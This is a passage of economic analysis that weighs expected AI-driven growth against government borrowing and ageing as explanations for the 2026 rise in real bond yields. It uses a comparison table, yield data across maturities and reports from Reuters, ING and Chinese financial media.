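| | Expected growth from AI | Government borrowing | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth forecasts | Rise | Little change, or fall | Fall |
| Government yields compared with yields on other safe debt | Rise together | Government yields rise more | Government yields fall more |
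| When yields move | On news about AI and its economic effects | On news about budgets and elections | Over decades |
| Which maturities move most | Those that extend past the expected boom | Long ones, through the term premium | All, gradually |

The second row is probably the most useful for separating the effect of AI expectations from that of government borrowing. Heavy government borrowing erodes the convenience yield on government bonds, so the government's borrowing costs rise relative to those of the safest companies. Faster expected growth should raise both borrowing costs. Borrowing by AI companies would raise their own yields more than the government's.

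Comparing yields across maturities helps identify expectations of transformative AI only if investors expect it around a particular date. In the bond example, where growth explodes after year ten, the ten-year yield would not change, but the rate for the following twenty years would rise by about 0.5 percentage points at p = 10% and 3.5 at p = 50%. If ten-year and 30-year yields rise by the same amount, an expected boom starting after 2036 is a poor explanation. But heavy government borrowing can also raise long yields more than short ones, so economists would first have to remove the term premium.

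Yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models (third row), which is evidence against AI as a cause of their recent rise. Ageing cannot explain any sudden movement, and in most economic models it lowers real rates.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in the ten-year Treasury yield between late February and September was in the real yield, so higher expected inflation was not the main cause. Real yields in other major economies also reached their highest level in more than a decade, according to Reuters (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Worldwide growth from AI would produce this pattern, but so would heavy borrowing by many governments at once.

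The amounts borrowed suggest that government borrowing affects real rates more than technology companies' borrowing does. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). The expected US budget deficit for the year was $1.9 trillion.

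Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, but consider inflation and deficits more important (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). The ordinary 30-year yield rose by about one percentage point between its low in February and its high in October (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week*, 2026). In the bond example, a fifth of that rise, or 0.2 points, would correspond to a 6% chance of explosive growth. With a slope between 0.5 and 1, it would also fit an increase in growth of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year that investors considered certain.

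Investors sold AI shares heavily in November 2026, but the ten-year real yield rose. If hopes of AI growth had been holding real yields up, yields should have fallen as those hopes faded. Ten-year expected inflation, measured from bond prices, fell from 2.36% to 2.15%, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓！通胀挂钩债券跑输传统国债幅度创近四年之最* (2026). The article attributes this to cheaper oil, fears that AI investment would slow, and central banks in the United States and Britain that seemed readier to raise rates. Tighter monetary policy could explain both the higher real yield and the fall in share prices, so the month is only weak evidence against the AI explanation.
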